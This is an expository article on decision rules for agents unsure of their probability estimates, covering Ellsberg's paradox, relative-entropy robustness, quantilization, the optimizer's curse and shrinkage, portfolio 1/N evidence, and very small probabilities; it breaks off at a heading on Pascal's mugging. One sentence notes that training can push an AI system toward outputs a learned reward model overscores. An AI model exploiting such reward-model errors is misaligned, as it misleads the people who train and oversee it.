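# Decision rules for agents that are uncertain about their own probability estimates

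## Choosing when the probabilities themselves may be wrong

A decision rule is a procedure that an agent, such as a person, government, company or computer program, uses to choose among options whose results are uncertain. The standard rule in economics and statistics is to assign a probability to each possible result, average the results using those probabilities as weights, and choose the option with the highest average. This average is only as reliable as the probabilities, which are often poor because they come from a handful of past cases, a model that experts dispute, or a guess.

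Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have proposed several other rules for agents whose probability estimates may be wrong. Maximin ranks options by their worst case, and minimax regret ranks them by how far each could fall short of the best alternative. Risk-averse rules give extra weight to bad outcomes. Robust rules start from a best estimate and allow for a limited error in it. A quantilizing agent chooses at random from the higher-ranked actions in a range of ordinary ones. An agent that maximises using bad estimates can be reckless, but one that guards against every conceivable error may never act. Much of the debate is over whether some rule can limit the loss from a wrong estimate and avoid both problems.

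An option is a course of action open to the agent. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and that helps to settle what an option leads to. An outcome is what results from an option in a given state, and its utility is a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's own lights. Utilities are scaled for gambles, so that an even chance of 20 or nothing is worth as much as a sure 10. A probability estimate is the agent's figure for how likely a state is. The expected value of an option a is the sum, over all states s, of probability times utility:

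EV(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

When an agent uses its own probability estimates in this formula, the result is the option's estimated value, which can be far from the average the option would actually return.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Under risk, the agent knows the correct probabilities but not the outcome, like a gambler at a fair roulette wheel. Under ambiguity, the correct probabilities are among the candidates the agent is considering, but it does not know which they are. Under misspecification, none of the candidates is correct.

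In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) point out that formal work has often followed the statistician Abraham Wald in assuming that the correct model is among those the agent considers. They think this assumption is often doubtful because people deliberately simplify when they build models. Their example is a policy maker who has several climate models and suspects that all of them are approximations.

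*Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) distinguishes ambiguity, which is doubt about a statistical model's prior, from misspecification, which is doubt about its likelihood. The prior is the weight the agent puts on each parameter value, and the likelihood is the probability of each outcome if a given parameter value is the true one. More data can greatly reduce ambiguity, because the evidence tends to favour the correct parameter value. If the likelihood is misspecified, more data can only move the agent towards the least bad parameter value, and the agent may become very confident in a model that is still wrong.

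### Ellsberg's urns

Ambiguity may need separate treatment, because many thoughtful people do not simply settle on a middling figure for an uncertain probability and treat it as known. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg described bets on which their choices fit no single probability distribution. These choices violate the axioms for rational choice that the statistician Leonard Savage had given earlier, under which an agent's choices always fit some single distribution.

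One version of Ellsberg's problem has two urns. The first holds 100 balls, red and black, in a proportion the bettor does not know. The second holds exactly 50 of each. The bettor wins $100 if the ball drawn is the colour they bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for both red and black they preferred to bet on the 50–50 urn. Let r be the probability of red in the unknown urn. Their preference for red implies that r is below 1/2, while their preference for black implies that 1 − r is below 1/2, so r would also have to be above 1/2. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, which also requires r to be both above and below 1/2.

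The better-known version has one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are each either black or yellow, in unknown proportion. The bettor chooses first between the top two bets in this table, then between the bottom two.

| Bet | Wins $100 on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
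| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

People very often take I over II and IV over III. Let b be the probability of black. Taking I over II implies that b is less than 1/3. Bet III wins with probability 1 − b, so taking IV over III implies that 1 − b is less than 2/3, and so b is more than 1/3. Changing the utilities does not remove this contradiction. Every bet ends in $100 or nothing, so anyone who maximises expected utility takes whichever bet is more likely to win, however risk-averse they are. Fear of the worst outcome cannot explain the choices either, since the worst outcome is $0 in all four bets.

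What the favoured bets have in common is that their odds are known. Ellsberg traced the pattern to the quality of the information behind an estimate: how much there is, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree. Ambiguity in his sense can be high even when information is plentiful, if it conflicts. He also gave a formula to show that the choices are orderly. The agent takes its best-guess distribution and the full set of distributions it regards as reasonable. It then scores each bet as

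ρ · (expected value on the best guess) + (1 − ρ) · (lowest expected value in the set)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is its confidence in the best guess. Put the utility of $100 at 6, let the best guess be equal numbers of each colour, and set ρ at 1/4. Bets I and II then score 2 and 0.5, and bets III and IV score 2.5 and 4, which reproduces the common choices. As ρ rises towards 1 the scores within each pair converge and the effect fades.

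People's answers shifted roughly as this formula implies. After seeing a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red ball and one black, they were still reluctant to bet on it, but less so. Many still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, so they were willing to give up a little expected value for known odds. If the known odds got bad enough, they would switch to the unknown urn.

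Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to colleagues and seminar audiences rather than running a controlled experiment, and he reported no counts. Some respondents, including the economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu, kept to the axioms. Ellsberg gave more weight to those who kept choosing as before after he had shown them the conflict, a group that at one point included Savage himself. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), a survey of the later literature, describes ambiguity as ubiquitous in the real world and as a violation of the hypothesis that subjective probabilities can represent a person's beliefs.

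A critic can object that choosing this way counts the bad possibilities twice, because the best guess already includes them at their proper weight. Ellsberg imagined the reply that an estimate and one's trust in it are separate judgments. An agent might bet pennies on its best guess but, when the stakes are high, still want to know how much it could reasonably expect to lose if the guess is bad. Ellsberg did not claim to have settled the dispute, but his urn examples do show that many careful people want to use information in choosing that a single probability leaves out.

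### Four plans

An agent has to make a single choice among four plans. One is to do nothing, which yields 0 for certain. The other three either succeed or fail, and for each the agent has an estimated chance of success and a range that it thinks contains the true chance.

| Plan | Payoff if it succeeds | Payoff if it fails | Estimated chance of success | Range for that chance | Estimated value | Range of expected value | Share of base distribution |
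|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Routine | 10 | −10 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 8 | 7 to 9 | 50% |
| Ambitious | 30 | −40 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 16 | 2 to 23 | 29% |
| Extreme | 1,000 | −100 | 0.12 | 0 to 0.20 | 32 | −100 to 120 | 1% |

The payoffs are utilities, except where a risk-averse rule transforms them. The last column gives the base distribution, which is how often a trusted source of decisions, such as a competent human, would pick each plan. These frequencies are not the plans' chances of success.

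The ambitious plan has an estimated value of 0.80 × 30 − 0.20 × 40 = 16. Its value is 0.60 × 30 − 0.40 × 40 = 2 at the bottom of the range and 0.90 × 30 − 0.10 × 40 = 23 at the top. The other rows are calculated the same way.

An error in the estimate matters much more for some plans than for others. If the true chance of success is one percentage point lower than the agent thinks, the routine plan's expected value falls by 0.2, the ambitious plan's by 0.7 and the extreme plan's by 11. The routine plan breaks even at a success chance of 0.50 and the ambitious plan at about 0.57, and each plan's whole range lies above its break-even point. The extreme plan breaks even at about 0.09, which is inside its range and only three percentage points below the estimate.

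### Representing doubt about an estimate

The table contains a best estimate, a range and a base distribution. An agent could express its doubt in at least four ways, each requiring different knowledge.

The agent could put a probability distribution over the probabilities. Hansen and Sargent describe this as a two-stage lottery, in which the first draw determines which model is true and the second determines the outcome, using that model's probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the extreme plan is unworkable, with a success probability of 0, and a 60% chance that its success probability is 0.20. The average success probability is 0.12, and the estimated value is 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 120 = 32, the same as if 0.12 were a known frequency. The distribution over probabilities therefore makes no difference to a single choice by an agent that maximises expected value.

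Assigning weights to several candidate models does change how the agent learns. If the agent watches one comparable attempt fail, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the plan is unworkable from 40% to about 45%. The overall chance of success drops to about 0.109 and the estimated value to 20. If the agent had known that the frequency was 0.12, the same failure would have left the value at 32. But the agent needs a full list of candidate models and a weight for each, and an agent that distrusts its estimate may have no better reason to trust its weights.

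An agent that uses a set of probabilities drops the weights and records only which values it cannot rule out. The range column is a set of this kind. In the three-colour urn, counting the balls shows that the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. For the extreme plan, the limits come from judgment, and the result depends heavily on them. The set alone gives 0.20 the same status as 0.12 and excludes 0.21, though evidence is unlikely to justify such a sharp cutoff. Ellsberg's formula softens this by using a best guess alongside the set.

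A distance from a reference model removes the sharp line. The agent names one best-estimate distribution q, the reference model, and treats every other distribution p as less plausible the further it lies from q. The usual measure, in the work of Hansen, Sargent and others, is relative entropy:

R(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

This distance is zero when p and q agree. Otherwise it is the average evidence per trial against q if p is true, so data would be slow to reveal an error when the distance is small. The distance is about 0.012 if the routine plan's success chance is really 0.85 rather than 0.90, about 0.105 if the ambitious plan's is 0.60 rather than 0.80, and about 0.128 if the extreme plan's is 0 rather than 0.12.

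The agent has to supply the reference model and decide how much distance from it to allow for, which the formula does not determine. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that if an agent allows for too many ways of being wrong, there may be little of value left to say about the decision. Relative entropy also cannot account for outcomes that the reference model q rules out, because it is infinite for any p that gives them some probability. If the reference model has the extreme plan paying either 1,000 or −100, no finite allowance for error will cover a loss of 10,000.

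A decision rule can use both a set of models and a measure of distance from it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues start with a set of models that the agent has substantive reasons to consider, then measure how far any other distribution is from the nearest model in the set. The set represents ambiguity, and the distance represents the agent's fear that every model in the set is wrong. If the agent gives no credence to distributions outside the set, only ambiguity remains.

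A trusted base distribution assigns probabilities to actions rather than to states or outcomes. It comes from work on AI systems that may have been given badly specified goals. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor, gives the example of weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The distribution keeps the agent near ordinary behaviour while it looks for something better. This guards against wrong utilities as well as wrong probabilities. Either can give an action a hidden cost, which is the amount by which its estimated value exceeds its true value.

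Here the agent doesn't need to list the ways its estimates could fail, but it does need a reason to believe that actions from this source are acceptable on average. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers one. People who specify a goal may forget to penalise some failures, but they should remember to penalise the mistakes they often make themselves. This is a reason to trust the actions on average, not each one individually, so the extreme plan's 1% share doesn't show that the plan is safe. MIRI also cautions that results depend strongly on how the designer specifies the distribution, and in an unfamiliar situation there may be no record of sensible choices to build it from.

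## Maximising expected value and the optimizer's curse

An agent that maximises expected value takes the option with the highest estimated value. Of the four plans, that is the extreme plan, at 32, followed by the ambitious plan at 16. The agent chooses the extreme plan despite estimating an 88% chance that it will fail and lose 100. A small overestimate of the chance of success could make this the wrong choice. If the true chance is below about 0.105, rather than the estimated 0.12, the extreme plan is worth less than the ambitious plan's 16.

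### Savage's argument

The best-known defence of the rule, in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), starts from an agent's preferences among acts rather than from probabilities. An act leads to a definite outcome in each possible state. Savage proposed conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet. The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are not circular. If it prefers one outcome to another, it does so whichever state produces them. If it would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, it makes the same choice when the prize changes. A more technical condition requires that the agent can divide the states into pieces so small that changing an act's outcome on any one piece never reverses a preference between two acts.

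The most criticized condition is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect which act the agent prefers. Bets on a ball drawn from Ellsberg's 90-ball urn test this. Bets I and II both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Bets III and IV are the same two bets, except that each pays $100 on yellow. Since yellow makes no difference within either pair, an agent that takes I over II should take III over IV, but most people take I over II and IV over III.

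Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if it had a single probability distribution and a utility function and maximised expected utility. The distribution is unique, and so is the utility function, apart from its zero point and unit. Savage derived the probabilities from the agent's preferences between bets. An agent that would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow treats rain as more likely, and comparing rain with combinations of small, equally likely events gives rain a numerical probability.

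Anyone who rejects expected-value maximisation therefore has to reject at least one condition, even though each looks reasonable on its own. But the conditions only require the agent's preferences to be consistent with one another. An agent that was certain the extreme plan would succeed could meet all of them. Savage's theorem supports maximising with the probabilities implied by an agent's considered preferences. It gives no reason to treat a figure from a quick study or a doubtful model as one of those probabilities, and the case for correcting estimates depends on this distinction.

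### Doubt and the value of information

The 40–60 mixture over the extreme plan's success chance gave the same estimated value as a known chance of 0.12. This holds for any option and any mixture. Suppose the agent gives weight w(m) to each candidate model m, and model m gives state s the probability p(s|m). The average of the models' expected values is

Σₘ w(m) · Σₛ p(s|m) · u(a, s) = Σₛ [ Σₘ w(m) · p(s|m) ] · u(a, s)

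The expression in square brackets is the average probability of state s. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so the agent can swap the order of the sums, and only the average probabilities affect a single choice. Two plans with the same average probabilities and payoffs have the same expected value, even if one plan's averages come from thousands of trials and the other's from a guess.

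Doubt does matter when the agent can learn something before it chooses. In the 40–60 mixture, the extreme plan either cannot work or succeeds one time in five. If the agent could find out which is true, it would take the ambitious plan in the bad case, for 16, and the extreme plan in the good case, for 120. The expected value of finding out first is therefore 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 120 = 78.4. Choosing at once is worth 32, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 46.4 to find out. If the extreme plan's chance of success were a known frequency of 0.12, the research would be worth nothing.

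Partial evidence is worth less, and sometimes nothing. Watching one comparable attempt cannot change the agent's choice, since even a failure leaves the extreme plan at 20, still above the ambitious plan's 16. Two failures would lower it to about 7.8, and the agent would switch to the ambitious plan. Watching two attempts is therefore worth about 6.5, the 0.784 chance of two failures multiplied by the gain of about 8.2 from switching. A maximiser can thus be quite cautious while it has time to investigate, but it ignores how unsure it is once it has to choose.

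### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Estimates usually contain errors, and choosing the option with the highest estimate favours options whose value has been overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an agent who chooses this way should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. They named the effect after the optimiser because the bias comes from selection.

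The derivation takes only a few lines. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, meaning the expected value that an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. Let Vᵢ be the estimate from the analysis that the agent can actually afford. The estimates are unbiased, so for any given true values each Vᵢ averages out at μᵢ. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate; call it c, for chosen. Call the option that is truly best b. Then, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the proof,

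V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The chosen option, c, has an estimate at least as high as that of the best option, b, and a true value no higher than b's. Estimate minus true value is therefore at least as large for c as for b. Averaged over the errors, this difference is zero for b, because b's estimate is unbiased and the errors do not affect which option is b. The average difference for c must therefore be zero or more, and it is positive whenever errors can give another option a higher estimate than b.

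Suppose an agent picks whichever of two options has the higher estimated value. The options have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks an option that it overrates by 10. The other 25% of the time, both estimates are too low, and it picks an option that it underrates by 10. On average, it overestimates the value of the option it picks by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5.

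Smith and Winkler's main illustration has three options, each with a true value of zero. The errors in the estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below zero only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. More generally, the highest of n independent estimates is below v with probability F(v)ⁿ, where F is the cumulative distribution of a single estimate. For three options, the mean of the highest estimate is 0.85, so an agent that chooses the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average but gets 0.

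The gap widens as the number of options grows, though more and more slowly. These are Smith and Winkler's figures for options of equal true value, as Ben-Haim reproduces them:

| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

With 30 options the gap is about two standard deviations, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook (quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Muehlhauser, 2011). Searching over a very large number of options can make the gap larger, as when training pushes an AI system towards whatever a learned reward model scores too highly.

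Equal true values are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate the options. When the options really differ, the best one wins more often and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler tested this with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and errors with a standard deviation of 1, but a fault in their simulation made the effect look much too small. The figures here are from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007):

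| Δ, the gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the best | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Noisier estimates increase the expected disappointment because the errors are larger and more often determine which option is chosen. Suppose three options have true values of −2, 0 and 2. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.21. If the standard deviation doubles, the gap between neighbouring options is only one standard deviation, and the expected disappointment is 2 × 0.54 = 1.08, about five times as much. For a gap of one standard deviation, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of the correct 0.54.

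Errors that the options share do less harm. In Smith and Winkler's example, several plans for developing one oil field all rely on the same estimate of how much oil there is. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but the error doesn't favour any plan over the others. In the two-option example, perfectly matched errors reduce the average overestimate from 5 to 0.

An agent can be disappointed without having chosen badly. If its three options are all worth zero, no choice would have done better. Gelman (2026) makes this point about decision trees in *The optimizer's curse*. The agent may choose as well as it can at each branch, but it will overvalue the whole tree if it adds up the estimates for the branches it picked. This does harm when the agent uses the inflated figure for something else, such as setting a budget or deciding whether to act at all. An agent choosing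 among several worthless projects could easily conclude that the one with the highest estimate is better than doing nothing.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the result of an analysis as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with what the agent believed beforehand. When both the prior beliefs and the errors are normal, this takes a simple form. Suppose that, before the analysis, the agent expects true values to be spread around a mean m with variance τ², and that the analysis adds an error with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, once the agent has an estimate V, the probability density of a true value μ is proportional to

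exp( −(μ − m)² / 2τ² ) · exp( −(V − μ)² / 2σ² )

This is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak the two exponents balance, which gives (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the adjusted value:

adjusted value = m + k · (V − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction k is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences among the options. It determines how far the estimate moves toward the prior mean, an adjustment statisticians call shrinkage. If the analysis is very precise, k is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. If the errors are much larger than the real differences, k is close to 0 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the prior mean.

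The adjustment removes the curse because the adjusted value is the expected true value given all the estimates. The agent chooses from those same estimates, so knowing which option ranked highest adds no information. Suppose three options have true values that vary around zero with a variance of 1, and the estimation errors also have a variance of 1. The top-ranked option's raw estimate averages 1.20, while its true value averages 0.60. Since k is 1/2, its adjusted value also averages 0.60.

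If every option has the same prior and the same error variance, shrinkage lowers the agent's expectations without changing the ranking. Unequal errors can change the ranking. One reader of Muehlhauser's post gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. These errors have a standard deviation of about 8, so the highest of nine such labels would typically overstate its box's contents by about 12. Choosing the box labelled 60 over the first box would cost the agent five coins.

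The four plans have the same structure if their estimated values come from a quick study that the agent has not yet weighed against its general experience of such plans. Suppose that experience suggests true values are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. We can roughly take the standard deviation of the error in each plan's estimate to be a quarter of the width of its range of expected value.

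| Plan | Estimated value | Standard deviation of error | k | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 8.0 |
| Ambitious | 16 | 5.25 | 0.784 | 12.5 |
| Extreme | 32 | 55 | 0.032 | 1.0 |

The agent still maximises expected value, but it now chooses the ambitious plan. The extreme plan drops from first place to just above doing nothing, because an estimate with errors that large is weak evidence of the plan's worth. The adjustment would be a mistake if the agent had already accounted for how such plans usually turn out when it arrived at 0.12, since it would then be counting its prior experience twice.

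Agents can also deal with the curse by making a fresh, independent estimate of the leading option's value. The error in this estimate did not affect the selection, so the estimate is unbiased. Another reader of Muehlhauser's post recommended scrutinising the best-looking options most, where finding a mistake would help the agent most.

### When the correction is wrong

Shrinkage removes the expected disappointment only if the prior and the error model are right. Ben-Haim accepts Smith and Winkler's result but asks where the prior and the error model would come from.

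A wrong prior leaves part of the curse in place. In the earlier example, three options are all truly worth zero and their estimates have an error variance of 1. If the agent assumes that the true values also have a variance of 1, it halves each estimate. The chosen option's adjusted estimate averages about 0.42 while its true value is 0, so half the original gap remains.

Underestimating the errors has a similar effect. Suppose the true values do vary with a standard deviation of 1, but the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the agent thinks it is 1. The agent uses k = 0.5 when the correct figure is 0.2. On average, it expects about 0.95 from its choice and gets about 0.38. If an agent shrinks its estimates too much, its choices turn out better on average than it predicted, but it may pass over options that were worth taking.

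The choice among the four plans depends heavily on the prior. The ambitious plan has the highest adjusted value if true values vary with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent instead thinks the standard deviation is 100, the extreme plan's adjusted value is about 24.6 and the ambitious plan's is about 16.0. The extreme plan overtakes the ambitious plan at a standard deviation of about 54. An agent that has seen few comparable plans would struggle to justify an estimate either above or below that figure.

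If there are many comparable options, the agent can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves. The spread of the estimates reflects both real differences between the options and errors, so if the estimates have a variance of 5 and the errors a variance of 4, the options' true values have a variance of about 1. Statisticians do this with hierarchical models, which treat the mean and spread of the true values as unknowns to learn from the data. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach and that he and two colleagues arrived at it independently in a paper published a year later. The agent still needs an estimate of the error variance and a reason to group the options together, and it has little basis for either when choosing among four very different plans.

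The normal distribution may also be the wrong shape. It allows for any loss, but the extreme plan can never be worth less than −100. Normal shrinkage multiplies every estimate's distance from the prior mean by a fixed fraction if the assumed error stays the same, so the agent will choose a plan with a large enough estimate however unreliable that estimate is. This matters for plans with enormous payoffs. And if every model the agent considers omits some way for a plan to fail, shrinking towards a prior that also omits it will not correct the error.

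### A test on investment portfolios

Portfolio choice is a demanding test of optimisation with estimated inputs, because investors have long records of returns and can later see how a portfolio performed. The standard method, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, sets each asset's share to maximise the portfolio's expected return minus a penalty for its variance. It is a risk-averse variant of expected-value maximisation and is just as exposed to errors that selection magnifies. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, wrote that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximise the effects of input errors.

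*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), a draft of an article published in 2009, gives an example of how large the effect can be. Two assets each have a true average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and the correlation between their returns is 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates a 9% return for one of them, the formula recommends putting 635% of the investor's wealth into that asset and −535% into the other, which means borrowing and selling the second asset to help pay for the first. Because the assets are almost interchangeable, even a small difference in their estimated returns leads the formula to recommend huge positions.

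DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 portfolio models with the simplest alternative, which puts 1/N of wealth into each of N assets. They used seven datasets of monthly returns. Each month they estimated the models' inputs from the previous 120 months, formed the portfolios and recorded the following month's returns. Using the previous 60 months instead gave similar results.

One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. They also calculated the ratio that the standard method would have reached if the investor had known the whole record in advance. For three of the datasets, the monthly ratios were:

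| Dataset | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US S&P 500 index | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US share portfolios sorted by company size and value, with four market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

Optimisation easily beats equal shares with hindsight, but the standard method did worse than equal shares in every dataset when it used only past data. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal shares on the Sharpe ratio, a measure of value to a risk-averse investor, or the amount of trading required.

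Some of the models shrink the estimates. The Bayes–Stein model, for example, pulls each asset's estimated return towards a common mean, by between 31% and 66% of the distance in these datasets. It had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal shares in every dataset but one, where the difference was not statistically significant. The shrinkage was too weak, leaving the portfolios much closer to the unadjusted ones than to the best ones in hindsight. Models that ignored estimated returns and banned short selling (the sale of borrowed assets) did better, but they had no consistent advantage over equal shares.

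DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the standard method would need. If the investor knows how returns vary together but has to estimate the average returns from M months of data, equal shares come out ahead on average when

S*² − S₁² < N / M

where S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and S₁ is that of equal shares. Suppose these are 0.20 and 0.15 a month. With 25 assets, the investor would need more than 25 / 0.0175, or about 1,430 months. Having to estimate how returns vary together raises the requirement further. With parameters that matched the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues found that the standard method needed more than 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50. That is at least 250 and 500 years, while investors typically use five or ten.

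Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied that the inputs were at fault. Short rolling samples often produce expected returns too implausible for any sensible investor to act on. They reported that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares even with naive inputs, as long as the expected returns do not come from such samples. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

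The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues used equal shares as a benchmark, not as a recommended strategy, and they too called for better estimates of expected returns. Longer records may not be enough to produce such estimates, since their results hardly changed when they let the estimation window grow instead of dropping old months. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, give a theoretical reason for the difficulty. The usual estimated strategies fall short of the best Sharpe ratio when there are many assets relative to the length of the record, and in one simple model of returns equal shares become optimal as the number of assets grows.

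### Whether to mend the estimates or the rule

A Bayesian can accept that the optimizer's curse occurs and still defend expected-value maximisation. On this view, the output of an analysis is evidence for the agent's probability estimate, not the estimate itself. The curse affects agents that don't weigh this evidence against everything else they know. Once they do, Savage's argument applies again, and the option with the highest adjusted value is the right choice.

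If the prior and error model are correct, the adjusted figures already allow for the errors, and choosing the highest of them introduces no new bias. A reader objected under Muehlhauser's post that the adjusted figures are just another batch of estimates, so the agent faces the same problem again. This objection has force if the prior or error model is wrong, because the adjusted figures then contain errors of their own, and the agent will tend to choose options whose figures are too high.

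The agent could express its doubts about the prior as a distribution over several possible priors. This may give it a better average, but it will again act only on that average, because expected value is linear in the probabilities. It must still trust something, whether a prior, a distribution over priors or a model of its own errors.

The portfolio results are consistent with both sides of the dispute. DeMiguel and colleagues point out that banning short selling is mathematically equivalent to raising the estimated return of each asset the investor would otherwise short. A limit on the agent's actions can therefore have the same effect as a correction to its estimates. A Bayesian can say that the ban worked because it was a crude form of shrinkage. But the investor could impose it without specifying a prior, and it helped in several datasets where explicit shrinkage had done little.

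The Bayesian reply is right about the cause of the curse, and agents with good evidence about their own past errors should make the correction. The reply is weakest when an agent faces an unfamiliar choice like the extreme plan. A prior spread of 10 rules the plan out, while a spread of 100 makes it the best available. The agent must choose between such priors to correct its estimates, and it has no good way to tell which is right.

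### Agents that stop at a good-enough option

A satisficing agent accepts an option whose estimated value exceeds a set threshold, rather than looking for the best option. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) showed that this agent also overvalues what it chooses, because an option is more likely to pass the threshold if its value is overestimated. Marks regards this as the most general form of the problem. It covers both the optimizer's curse and the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

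The satisficer's curse can arise with a single option. Suppose the option is truly worth 0 and the error in its estimate is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent accepts the option only when the estimate exceeds a threshold t, the average estimate among accepted cases is φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t)), where φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t and Φ(t) is the area under the curve to the left of t. This average is 0.80 for a threshold of 0, 1.53 for a threshold of 1, and 2.37 for a threshold of 2. The overestimate at a threshold of 1 is almost as large as the one from picking the option with the highest estimate among ten equally good options. A higher threshold increases the overestimate because only a larger error can push the estimate above it.

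A modest threshold helps when the agent can meet it with an option it understands well. Suppose the agent wants a plan worth at least 5. The routine plan's estimate of 8 is six standard deviations above that, so it is very unlikely to pass only because of error. The same threshold offers little protection against the extreme plan. If that plan were truly worth 0, an estimate with a standard deviation of 55 would still exceed 5 about 46% of the time, and the estimates that did would average about 47. A satisficing agent that considered the extreme plan first would accept it at its estimate of 32. If the agent instead compared the plan's adjusted value of 1 with the threshold, it would reject the plan and keep looking, but the adjustment relies on the same uncertain prior as the maximiser's correction.

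## Tiny probabilities with enormous stakes

An error of one percentage point matters a great deal for the extreme plan, but much smaller errors matter when the payoff is larger. Suppose another plan also loses 100 if it fails, but gains a trillion if it succeeds. If its chance of success is one in ten billion, its expected value is about 0, which is worse than the ambitious plan's 16. If the chance is two in ten billion, its expected value is about 100, which is better than all four plans. The agent would have to watch tens of billions of attempts to tell these two chances apart.

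An error of δ in the estimated chance of success shifts a plan's expected value by δ times the difference between its payoffs for success and failure. If payoffs have no upper limit, any error, however small, can change which plan has the highest expected value when the payoff is large enough.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small probabilities usually come from an argument or a model, because nobody has seen enough cases to count. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure assumes the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A is the argument's being sound, then

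P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The case where the report is sound adds about one in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is flawed.

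One in 1,000 may be too low an estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which implies that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if they all faced the scrutiny that leading journals do. About 1–2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dosing error, even though staff have every reason to get the arithmetic right. An argument can also fail because its background theory or its model of the problem is inadequate. Yet *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, although nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

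Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument for a near-zero probability will usually raise the estimate rather than lower it, because almost any alternative figure is higher. Arguments that could be wrong can still provide reassurance, especially when they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail only one time in a million, and the second term in the example drops to one in a billion.

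The hardest quantity to estimate is the probability of the event if the argument fails. If that probability is one in a million rather than one in 1,000, the total in the original example is only about two in a billion. The formula shows that the report's figure is too low, but it cannot give a reliable replacement.

### Pascal's mugging

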